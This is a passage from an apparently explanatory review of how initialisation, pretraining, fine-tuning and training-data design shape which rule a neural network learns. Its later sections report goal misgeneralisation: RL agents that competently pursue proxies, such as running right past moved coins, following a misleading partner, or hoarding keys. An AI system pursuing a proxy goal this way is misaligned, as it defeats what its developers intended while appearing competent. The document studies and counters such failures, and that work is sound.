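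Restyling the validation images can even reverse a ranking. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs, compared with 82.6% for one trained on restyled images. On restyled photographs, the figures were 16.4% and 79.0%. The comparison on restyled photographs favours the second network because it had trained on exactly that kind of image. If developers use the same transformation for training and validation, a high score may show only that the model has adapted to that transformation. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this in their shape test by making the conflict images with a different restyling technique from the one they used for training.

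A low score on altered images can mislead too, since a model may fail because the images differ from its training data and not because it relied on a shortcut. Networks do badly on line drawings, for example, which could mean that they need texture or just that they were never trained on drawings. Geirhos and colleagues therefore preferred images with conflicting cues, where the type of mistake shows which cue the network used.

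## What does the starting point of training decide?

In the two-feature example, the starting weights determined whatever the training data did not. With a real network, a developer can set the size of the random starting weights, pretrain the network on other data, or choose which layers to fine-tune first.

### The size of the random weights

Developers usually draw each starting weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

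σ = d^(−γ),

where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the initialisation rate. The standard γ is about 0.5. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, that makes σ equal to 1/32, while γ = 0.8 makes it 1/256. A larger γ therefore means smaller weights.

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small arithmetic task to test how γ affects the rule that a transformer learns. The task has four symbols: 1 means "add 5", 2 means "add 1", 3 means "subtract 2" and 4 means "subtract 8". The input is a number x followed by two symbols, surrounded by irrelevant numbers, and the model has to apply both operations to x. The training data gave correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols. The researchers deliberately gave a wrong answer for the pair (3, 4), x − 6 instead of x − 10, and left out (4, 3).

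Two rules fit the training data. A model that has learned the four operations will answer x − 10 for (4, 3), but one that has memorised an answer for each pair, ignoring the order, will copy the false x − 6 from (3, 4).

Small starting weights favoured x − 10 and larger ones favoured x − 6. Deep models with very large starting weights failed even on pairs they had trained on. The team trained each model at nine learning rates and kept the best score for each rule, so the results show which rule a given scale of starting weights can lead to. A typical run may be less clear-cut. GPT-2, an early language model, showed the same trend.

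Zhang and colleagues explain this by how much the weights have to change. A network that starts with tiny weights can compute very little at first, so it has to enlarge them to fit the data, and learning four operations takes the least enlargement. A network that starts with larger weights can fit many patterns after slight adjustments, so it can learn ten separate answers, one for each unordered pair. With very large starting weights, it memorises the answer to every combination of pair and number.

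The inner workings of two-layer models fit this account. In models that had learned the operations, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately and the second layer merged the results. In models that copied the false answer, the first layer merged the two symbols before either was combined with the number, which lost the symbols' order. Small starting weights also led to condensation, in which the weights of many units point in a few shared directions, so a large network behaves like a smaller one.

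In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the false answer and left both orders of the pair out of the training data. Models with γ = 0.2 did badly even on new examples of familiar pairs. With γ = 0.5 they did well on familiar pairs and badly on the missing ones, and with γ = 0.8 they did well on both. A held-out test containing only familiar pairs would not have shown that 0.8 was better than the standard 0.5. Strengthening the weight decay (an L2 penalty) also moved models towards the general rule.

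### Compositional tasks

Both papers then tried more realistic tasks, comparing small starting weights and strong weight decay with large starting weights and weak decay:

- In SCAN, a model translates commands into actions. It sees "turn left" only on its own in training and must then handle longer commands that contain it.
- In COGS, a model turns sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. The test uses new kinds of combination.
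- In PrOntoQA, a model judges whether a chain of reasoning steps is correct.

Small weights with strong decay did better on all three. With 20,000 training examples from COGS, both settings exceeded 99% on the held-out test, but a large gap remained on new combinations. As the PrOntoQA dataset grew, models with large weights and weak decay trained more slowly at first, then faster again. Zhang and colleagues think these models memorised the examples until there were too many, then switched to reasoning.

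These comparisons change two things at once. On PrOntoQA, for example, γ rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while weight decay rose tenfold, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the starting weights. An experiment with an image generator better isolates their effect. The training data contained four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. When asked for a small red circle, which was not among the four, a generator with the standard starting scale drew a triangle, while generators with smaller starting weights drew a circle.

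In all of these tasks the intended rule is also the simplest one, but it need not be. In the diagonal linear network described earlier, tiny starting values led to the model that used only the wall. Small starting weights also make exceptions harder to learn. Models that began with small weights took longer to fit the data when more symbol pairs broke the arithmetic rule, while models that began with large weights took about the same time however many pairs broke it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a stronger preference for rules may weaken a model's memory for specific facts.

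### Starting scale in language model pretraining

Some of the same researchers have since extended this work to ordinary text. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) applied small starting weights and weight decay to language model pretraining. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) offers another explanation of why small starting weights favour reasoning, based on how the labels paired with each token shape the model's internal representation of that token.

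In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the benefit at first nearly disappeared in larger models. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the held-out loss by about 0.05 for a model with 100 million parameters but by only 0.003 for one with 1.5 billion.

They traced this to two standard parts of the architecture. One is a normalisation step, which divides a layer's values by

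√(variance + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero in the normalisation step and is commonly 0.00001. With γ = 1 and 2,048 inputs, the variance is about 0.00000024, so much smaller than ε that the step no longer normalises. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the larger model's loss by 0.038 at γ = 1 and by 0.001 at γ = 0.5. The other obstacle is the attention sink, a tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first token, regardless of what it is. Small weights made this worse, and adding a gate to the output of each attention head lowered the loss by another 0.047 at γ = 1, compared with 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

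With both changes, the advantage of small weights persisted as models grew, and was about equal to the gain from making the model 79% larger. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 2.7% to 7.6% on school mathematics problems and from 8.8% to 13.0% on trivia questions. All these scores are low, but the trivia results show no sign of a weaker memory for facts. Raising γ above 1 increased the loss. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to its input, and the total update is about d^(1−γ) times the size of the original input, so when γ is above 1 the layers barely change the input early in training.

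Held-out loss and general benchmarks can show that small initial weights produce a better language model on average. This would not establish whether a large model initialised this way also learns the intended rule when two rules score equally well. The evidence on that still comes from small models.

### What pretraining can supply

Pretrained weights, unlike random ones, contain information about the world. Cohen-Wang and colleagues predicted that pretraining helps only on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this by measuring the effective robustness of pretrained image classifiers, using models trained from scratch as the baseline.

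They altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the alterations produced test images that could also have turned up in training:

- In the first, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint. All test images had random tints.
- In the second, 500 of the 1,000 classes made up 20% of the training images and 80% of the test images.

The other two produced something new. The test images either had a tint when the training images had none, or were upside down.

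The team fine-tuned two pretrained models, CLIP and AugReg, using several methods. Neither showed much effective robustness to the misleading tints or the changed class frequencies, but both were considerably more robust to new tints and upside-down images than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

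As in the coin example, if a dataset contains enough exceptions to the shortcut, they determine how much the model uses it, wherever training starts. Very gentle fine-tuning can preserve some robustness, but in these experiments it gave lower accuracy on both the original and the changed data.

Pretraining did help in one case, when 90% of the training images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomly tinted images were then so rare that learning from them was a kind of extrapolation, and they cite a similar finding for text models. So the rule depends on how many counterexamples the training data contain, and pretraining might help when a shortcut never fails in training. In CoinRun, for example, a coin in the middle of a level is unlike anything the agent has seen. The success of pretraining on the version of Waterbirds with no mismatched backgrounds,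 mentioned earlier, is consistent with this.

The rule holds less consistently for naturally occurring changes. The team tested 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and 55 pretrained models, the largest of which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion images. Some of the pretrained models were far more robust than expected on ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to resemble the original, none of the pretrained models had an effective robustness above 1.80%.

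A classifier then sorted each changed dataset into familiar images, which could pass for ImageNet photographs, and unfamiliar ones, which could not. Pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar images among the sketches and in a third dataset of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, even after the team adjusted for those images being harder. But only 162 of about 51,000 sketches counted as familiar, so the result for familiar sketches is based on few images. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining barely helped with either kind. The team attributes this to ImageNet-V2's photographs being harder than the originals but not of a new type, so better extrapolation would correct few errors.

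More recent models still have the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared the worst-group performance of 194 models that, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text, and concluded that scaling is not enough to reduce bias.

### Sixty-four photographs

If pretraining already lets a model extrapolate, the fine-tuning data can be small and narrow, as long as they are unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They used an image-editing model to change the hair in photographs of women from blond to dark or the reverse. The editing model sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour too, so they kept only its changes to the hair. They put each original and its edited copy into the new dataset with opposite labels, so the two classes differed almost only in hair colour.

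A CLIP model fine-tuned on 64 of these images was accurate and more robust than the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images. Fine-tuning on all of CelebA made the model hardly more robust than training it from scratch on the same data.

The small dataset contained no men, but the team evaluated the model on groups that included blond men. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples, and they generalised less well from women to men. Editing provided the unbiased labels, but the model needed pretraining to be accurate and to generalise well to men. Choosing equal numbers of blond and dark-haired women without editing the images also worked, though less well.

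As with the counterfactual reviews described earlier, someone has to know what should determine the label.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A pretrained network usually needs a new output layer, because its old one was made for a different task. Developers normally give the new layer random weights and then train the whole network (full fine-tuning). They can also freeze everything else and train only the output layer (linear probing). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that full fine-tuning can damage what the network learned in pretraining.

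Their explanation starts from a picture in two dimensions, which is easy to follow with numbers added. Each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and the correct answer is x1 + x2. Pretraining has produced a single feature,

b1·x1 + b2·x2, with b1 = b2 = 1,

which is already perfect. The output layer multiplies it by v, so the right value of v is 1. But in all the fine-tuning data x2 is 0.

Linear probing changes only v, which ends at 1, and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b1 at the same time. It never changes b2, because an input that is always zero has no gradient. Training ends when v·b1 = 1, and with small steps b1² − v² keeps its initial value of 1 throughout. Together these two equations give

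v ≈ 0.79 and b1 ≈ 1.27.

The model is now right whenever x2 is 0, so its held-out score is perfect. But for the input (0, 1), it outputs v·b2 = 0.79 instead of 1. If v had started at 2, the output would be 1.82. Training stretched or shrank the feature in one direction only, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion.

Early stopping doesn't help here, because v climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Running linear probing first does help. Fine-tuning then starts at v = 1, where there is no error left to correct, so b1 doesn't change.

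For linear networks with two layers, the paper proves a general version. It assumes that some of the new inputs lie in directions absent from the training data. As the pretrained features approach perfection,

(error of linear probing) / (error of full fine-tuning) → 0

on those inputs, at whatever moment fine-tuning stops. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on the training distribution, because it can adapt them to the task.

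The experiments used six training datasets and ten out-of-distribution tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
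| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing in-distribution and about 7 points lower out-of-distribution. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would usually have picked the one that generalised worse. Out-of-distribution, linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are near-copies of the training distribution. Doing the two in sequence was best or tied for best, within the margin of error, on all ten out-of-distribution tests. It takes about as long as full fine-tuning because linear probing is quick.

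To check that distortion was the cause, Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test itself to choose each method's learning rate and stopping point. Full fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of individual animal photographs. The average was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar kinds. Familiar kinds moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the two-dimensional example one direction doesn't change at all. Linear probing before fine-tuning made both movements about 20 times smaller, which supports the remedy more strongly than the exact mechanism.

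Linear probing's advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With features from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better even out-of-distribution. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains and found the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' ranking, with linear probing the least accurate out-of-distribution (61%) and full fine-tuning the most accurate (73%). Freezing the features is evidently a poor default when they don't already suit the task.

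*Proxy-FDA* (2025) lists several other ways to stay close to the pretrained model, including combining it with the fine-tuned model and penalising the distance between their weights or features. Unlike the ordinary L2 penalty in the coin example, a penalty that pulls the weights towards their pretrained values keeps the benefit of a good starting point, but it also preserves any shortcut the pretrained model already uses.

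### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Linear probing gives a biased output layer when the data is biased, but with balanced data it can remove much of a network's reliance on a shortcut, even after ordinary training has finished.

The best-known version is deep feature reweighting, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way on the skewed data, threw away its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set in which every group was equally common. These are the accuracies in per cent before and after:

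| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The method's results are close to group DRO's, and it needs group labels only for the small balanced set. It works because ordinary training had already produced features for the birds as well as the backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but with no retraining it was 94% on the same birds against plain grey.

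That network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it could probably recognise birds before it saw Waterbirds. Without pretraining, a network can fail to learn the intended feature. The team trained one from scratch on images like Vasudeva and colleagues', with a digit above a vehicle, except that both halves always predicted the label. A new last layer could not recover the vehicle well from what this network had learned. It could recover the bottom image when that was another digit or an item of clothing, which are easier to learn, and it could recover the vehicle when the top digit was wrong in just 1% of the training images.

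A network's reliance on texture was also hard to remove by retraining only its last layer. Training a new last layer on restyled photographs raised the share of shape-based choices on Geirhos and colleagues' conflict images from 21% to 34%. The share was 81% for a network trained entirely on restyled photographs.

### The reply from medical images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on skin-lesion photographs with the coloured-patch shortcut described earlier. None of the malignant training images showed a patch, so the team pasted patches into some malignant images to get a balanced set.

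| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The paper reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining. A different group was worst afterwards, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose only to 77.7%. The share of patch-free benign lesions that the model classified as malignant rose from about 6% to 22%.

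The patch had made almost no difference to the original model's accuracy on malignant lesions. Much of its error on them probably came from the training data, which had more than seven benign images for every malignant one. Retraining on equal numbers would correct that by making the model more likely to answer "malignant", which also explains the extra false alarms.

Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of each image activated individual units in the second-to-last layer. Some units responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch, and retraining the last layer gave patch-only units zero weight. But a third kind responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can keep or drop such a unit but can't separate its two responses, and the retrained model kept some of these units. The team acknowledges that the activation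 maps may be inaccurate.

### Where the improvement comes from

Earlier experiments had suggested that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as skewed as the original training data. If so, nobody would need group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that the features of training images bunch together by class during training, so that a last layer fitted to fresh images would have more varied features to learn from. Their measurements did not support this, because the bunching did not seem to occur within the usual length of training.

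The balance of the data explained the results much better. Retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training when the new data had the same group proportions as the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the new data were better balanced and fell when they were less balanced.

Two methods that seem not to need group labels balance the groups indirectly. One gives each class equal weight. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so weighting blond and non-blond people equally more than triples the share of blond men. The other gives more weight to examples on which the original model did badly, which come disproportionately from the minority groups.

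Whitening the features before fitting the last layer may also help. Whitening rescales and recombines features so that they all have the same variance and none are correlated. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports a benefit from doing this. It removes advantages like the one the wall gets from its larger numbers in the coin example.

Since pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs and balanced retraining helps with biased data, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them on a task that needs both. They trained models to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2012, then tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, measuring accuracy in the region of the world where each model did worst. Each remedy made the model more robust than training from scratch, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The two remedies corrected errors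 on largely different images, and the combined model classified most of both sets correctly.

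## What do the reinforcement learning experiments show?

A classifier gives one answer to each input, whereas a reinforcement learning agent takes a long series of actions. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers call the agent's rule for choosing actions a policy. An agent can act skilfully and still end up in the wrong place, which makes it easier to tell what kind of mistake it has made than it would be with a classifier.

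Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation failure in CoinRun. When they change the contrast of the agent's input image, the agent no longer plays well, which is a capability failure. Moving the coin leads to goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays competent in the new setting but pursues something other than what earned its reward in training.

Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage than incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned its visual input upside down, it only got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. It kept following the partner even though its inputs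 included the penalties it was receiving.

### Training on 500 levels

The experiments in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured capability. A program generates each CoinRun level from a number, so the team could train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on new ones from the same generator. These are the percentages of levels that the agents completed:

| Number of training levels | Training levels completed | Unseen levels completed |
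| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 training levels, the agents failed on about one unseen level in five. The team then kept the number of levels at 500 and tried to narrow the gap:

- An L2 penalty and dropout both narrowed it. Dropout had the smaller effect, even though the agents with dropout trained for twice as long.
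- Covering random rectangles in each picture with random colours, a form of data augmentation, raised the score on unseen levels. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch of examples.
- Randomness helped more than any of these. The team either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or added a reward for unpredictable choices, and the two worked about equally well.

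Combining the rectangles, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using one alone. The team suggests that all three address much the same weakness. Combining randomness with the other methods had little success, and the team could not explain why.

Later experiments found that these methods interact. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019), adding dropout to CoinRun agents that already had weight decay and data augmentation made them significantly worse on test levels. An information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the picture reaches the part of the network that chooses actions, worked well with weight decay and data augmentation.

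*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (Song, Du and Jackson, 2019) shows that changing one setting can reverse the effect of another in an artificial environment. Giving more weight to distant rewards improved generalisation when the environment behaved randomly and worsened it otherwise. On CoinRun, making the agent's actions more random narrowed the range of batch sizes that worked.

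Regularisation methods also differ in how much they help when the game itself changes. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) trained agents on one mode of the Atari game Freeway and tested them on two others. Moderate dropout helped in both, but an L2 penalty did little in one.

### Moving the coin

The coin was at the far right in both the training levels and the unseen levels of CoinRun. The scores therefore measured how well the agents dodged obstacles, but could not show whether they were heading for the coin or just moving right.

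The same team's harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, has several coins scattered around each level. Agents with a memory component learned to collect them when trained on enough of these levels. Networks of this kind can evidently learn to look for coins when running right is not enough.

Langosco and colleagues' agents still picked up many of the moved coins, because some lay on their route. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) measured how often this happens by accident, using a simple program that ignores the picture and randomly alternates between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program got the coin in 55.50% of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent trained in the usual way got it in 59.13%, and Armstrong and colleagues think the difference could be due to better dodging. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall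 while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

Other researchers made the coin invisible to test whether it affected the agents' behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' replication, which used a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence on those agents.

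They also looked for the rule the agents had learned instead. Their learning algorithm uses a critic, which estimates future reward, to correct an actor, which chooses actions. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it.

The team then let agents pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but agents ran through the wall all 114 times they reached it. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. So even a critic that valued the coin correctly might not produce an actor that goes to it.

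In the two-feature example, augmenting the data by painting over the wall was enough to make the model use the coin. But a policy of running right doesn't need to see a wall, so it would earn the reward just as reliably in pictures without one. To penalise that policy, a developer has to change the level so that running right misses the coin.

Telling the two failures apart by watching agents is informal, so Langosco and colleagues also give a definition. They compare two explanations of a recorded path τ. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward R, which has the probability

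p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible each reward is beforehand. The other is that it comes from a "device", a policy with no goal, and they calculate p_dev(τ) in a similar way. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns little reward and yet p_agt is higher than p_dev.

In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 6.7% for a policy that had memorised its steps and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and someone has to choose η.

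### Two conditions and a bias

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations. There must also be a proxy, a different goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Most real tasks meet both conditions, so what the agent learns depends mainly on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm.

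The researchers expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. One reason could be simplicity bias. Another is that a proxy can provide more frequent feedback.

Their game Keys and Chests illustrates the second reason. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

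The first condition suggests that measures that usually improve generalisation, such as regularisation, may be useless or harmful here. An agent that has only memorised its training levels cannot pursue any goal competently in a new one. If an L2 penalty makes the agent better at dodging unfamiliar obstacles, the agent also becomes better at reaching the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if an agent that plans has learned a biased idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate model of the world lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

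No one appears to have published a direct test, such as training CoinRun agents with various L2 penalties, dropout rates or pretrained image networks and then moving the coin. The results are hard to predict. A pretrained image network might make the coin easier to recognise, but running right would still earn every reward. The random rectangles might even do harm, because they sometimes cover the coin while the reward stays the same. This resembles the two-feature example, where erasing the intended feature left the model using only the wall.

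Changing the agent's input is another way to influence its bias. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 master's thesis in which Giulio Starace gave agents a description of the task in words.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the bias seemed to favour colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

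Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of this behaviour to details of how the agent receives the picture. Shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made line-shaped objects disappear about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Each training run took 40 minutes of graphics processor time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

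The agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When the agents were then given a red line and a yellow gem, most went to the gem, as before, but many went to the line when it was green.

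Their explanation is that each agent had learned to rely mainly on one of the grids. The green line is missing from the red grid, so an agent using that grid can find only the gem. Both objects are visible in the green grid, where the line has the familiar shape. When the team replaced the patterned backgrounds with black and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them. An agent's choice in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

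The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so these experiments don't show how much each contributed. Rare seeds also produced unusual agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see one like it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used a different set of mazes to train agents to reach crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings in three colours. When presented with new objects, the agents generally followed the shape of their training goal more than its colour. So it isn't safe to assume that agents trained on images have a general preference for either colour or shape.

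### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young's main experiment comes closest to testing the effect of starting weights. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, then trained copies of each on eight different goals, for 108 agents in total. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

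These agents had trained with only one object in the maze, so nothing in training determined how they would choose between two. Their choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

After training on a second goal, agents were still attracted to features of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's influence grew, and the second goal's new feature had less influence than it would otherwise have had.

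Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's score is the sum of the scores w of its features. Training changes only the scores of the features that the current goal has. Leaving out differences in how easily the network learns each feature, the update is

w_new = w_old + ((v − φ·w_old) / ‖φ‖²)·φ,

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and v is the score that the goal has at the end of training. This is the same kind of projection as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem about starting weights.

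For example, if v is 1 and all scores start at zero, training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already scores 0.5, and training splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and ring. Red rises to 0.75 and ring to 0.25, while cross stays at 0.5. Offered a black cross and a black ring, this agent would go to the cross more often, although the ring was its most recent goal. An agent trained only on the red ring would favour the black ring.

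Brown and Young fitted the full model's settings only to agents trained on one goal, and the model also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so the order explains only a small part of the agents' behaviour. Each agent had only one random seed, so results for single agents are less reliable than patterns across many.

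### More varied levels

Starting weights matter less if the training levels rule out the proxy. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, their agents ran past it much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the error further.

Shah and colleagues instead moved the coin a short distance in most levels. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in the level. The training levels didn't have to include every later coin position, as long as running to the end was no longer enough.

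General variety in the training levels did not have this effect. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent had trained on 100,000 levels with varying obstacles and layouts, but the coin was always at the end. As with targeted augmentation, the benefit came from varying the particular feature that could mislead the agent.

Small variations are not always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner. When the researchers moved the cheese around within a region near the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

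It may also be hard to recognise which kind of variety matters. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and shields protect it from them. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step games solved the problem, but a developer would first have to realise that game length mattered.

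Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is anticipating all such differences before deploying an agent. Any condition that never changes during training could become part of a proxy.

### Learning from levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct an agent after training, using new levels that gave it no reward. The agent first learned to play levels where the coin was always at the end. They then had it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and recorded its first 50 steps in each.

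Their algorithm, ACE, compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the end of the level and the other to reaching the coin. ACE is proprietary, but it belongs to a family of methods that train several models to fit the same labelled data while relying on different features.

The team used the two candidates in two ways. One agent maximised their average, so it tried to do both things. For the other, a person looked at an image typical of each candidate and picked the right one, after which the agent trained for 100,000 more steps on the new levels using that candidate as its reward. The results on 50,000 levels were:

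| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Program that ignores the picture | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The person's choice supplied the one bit of information that the training levels had left open. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although Armstrong and colleagues describe CoinRun as solved. They did not compare it with an agent that had received real rewards for reaching moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the wrong goal and how many to obstacles.

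Other researchers have looked for help outside the training levels. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates whether a CoinRun agent can avoid the error by asking an expert for help when a situation is unfamiliar, and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using feedback from a language model.

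### Minimax regret

A developer who can generate many levels may not know which would expose a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use an algorithm to search for these levels during training. It looks for levels in which the agent has high regret, the difference between the best possible result and the agent's own.

Write V(π; θ) for the average total reward that a policy π earns in level θ, with later rewards counting for less. The regret is

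G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An agent that always runs right has almost no regret when the coin is at the end of the level, but high regret when the coin is far to the left.

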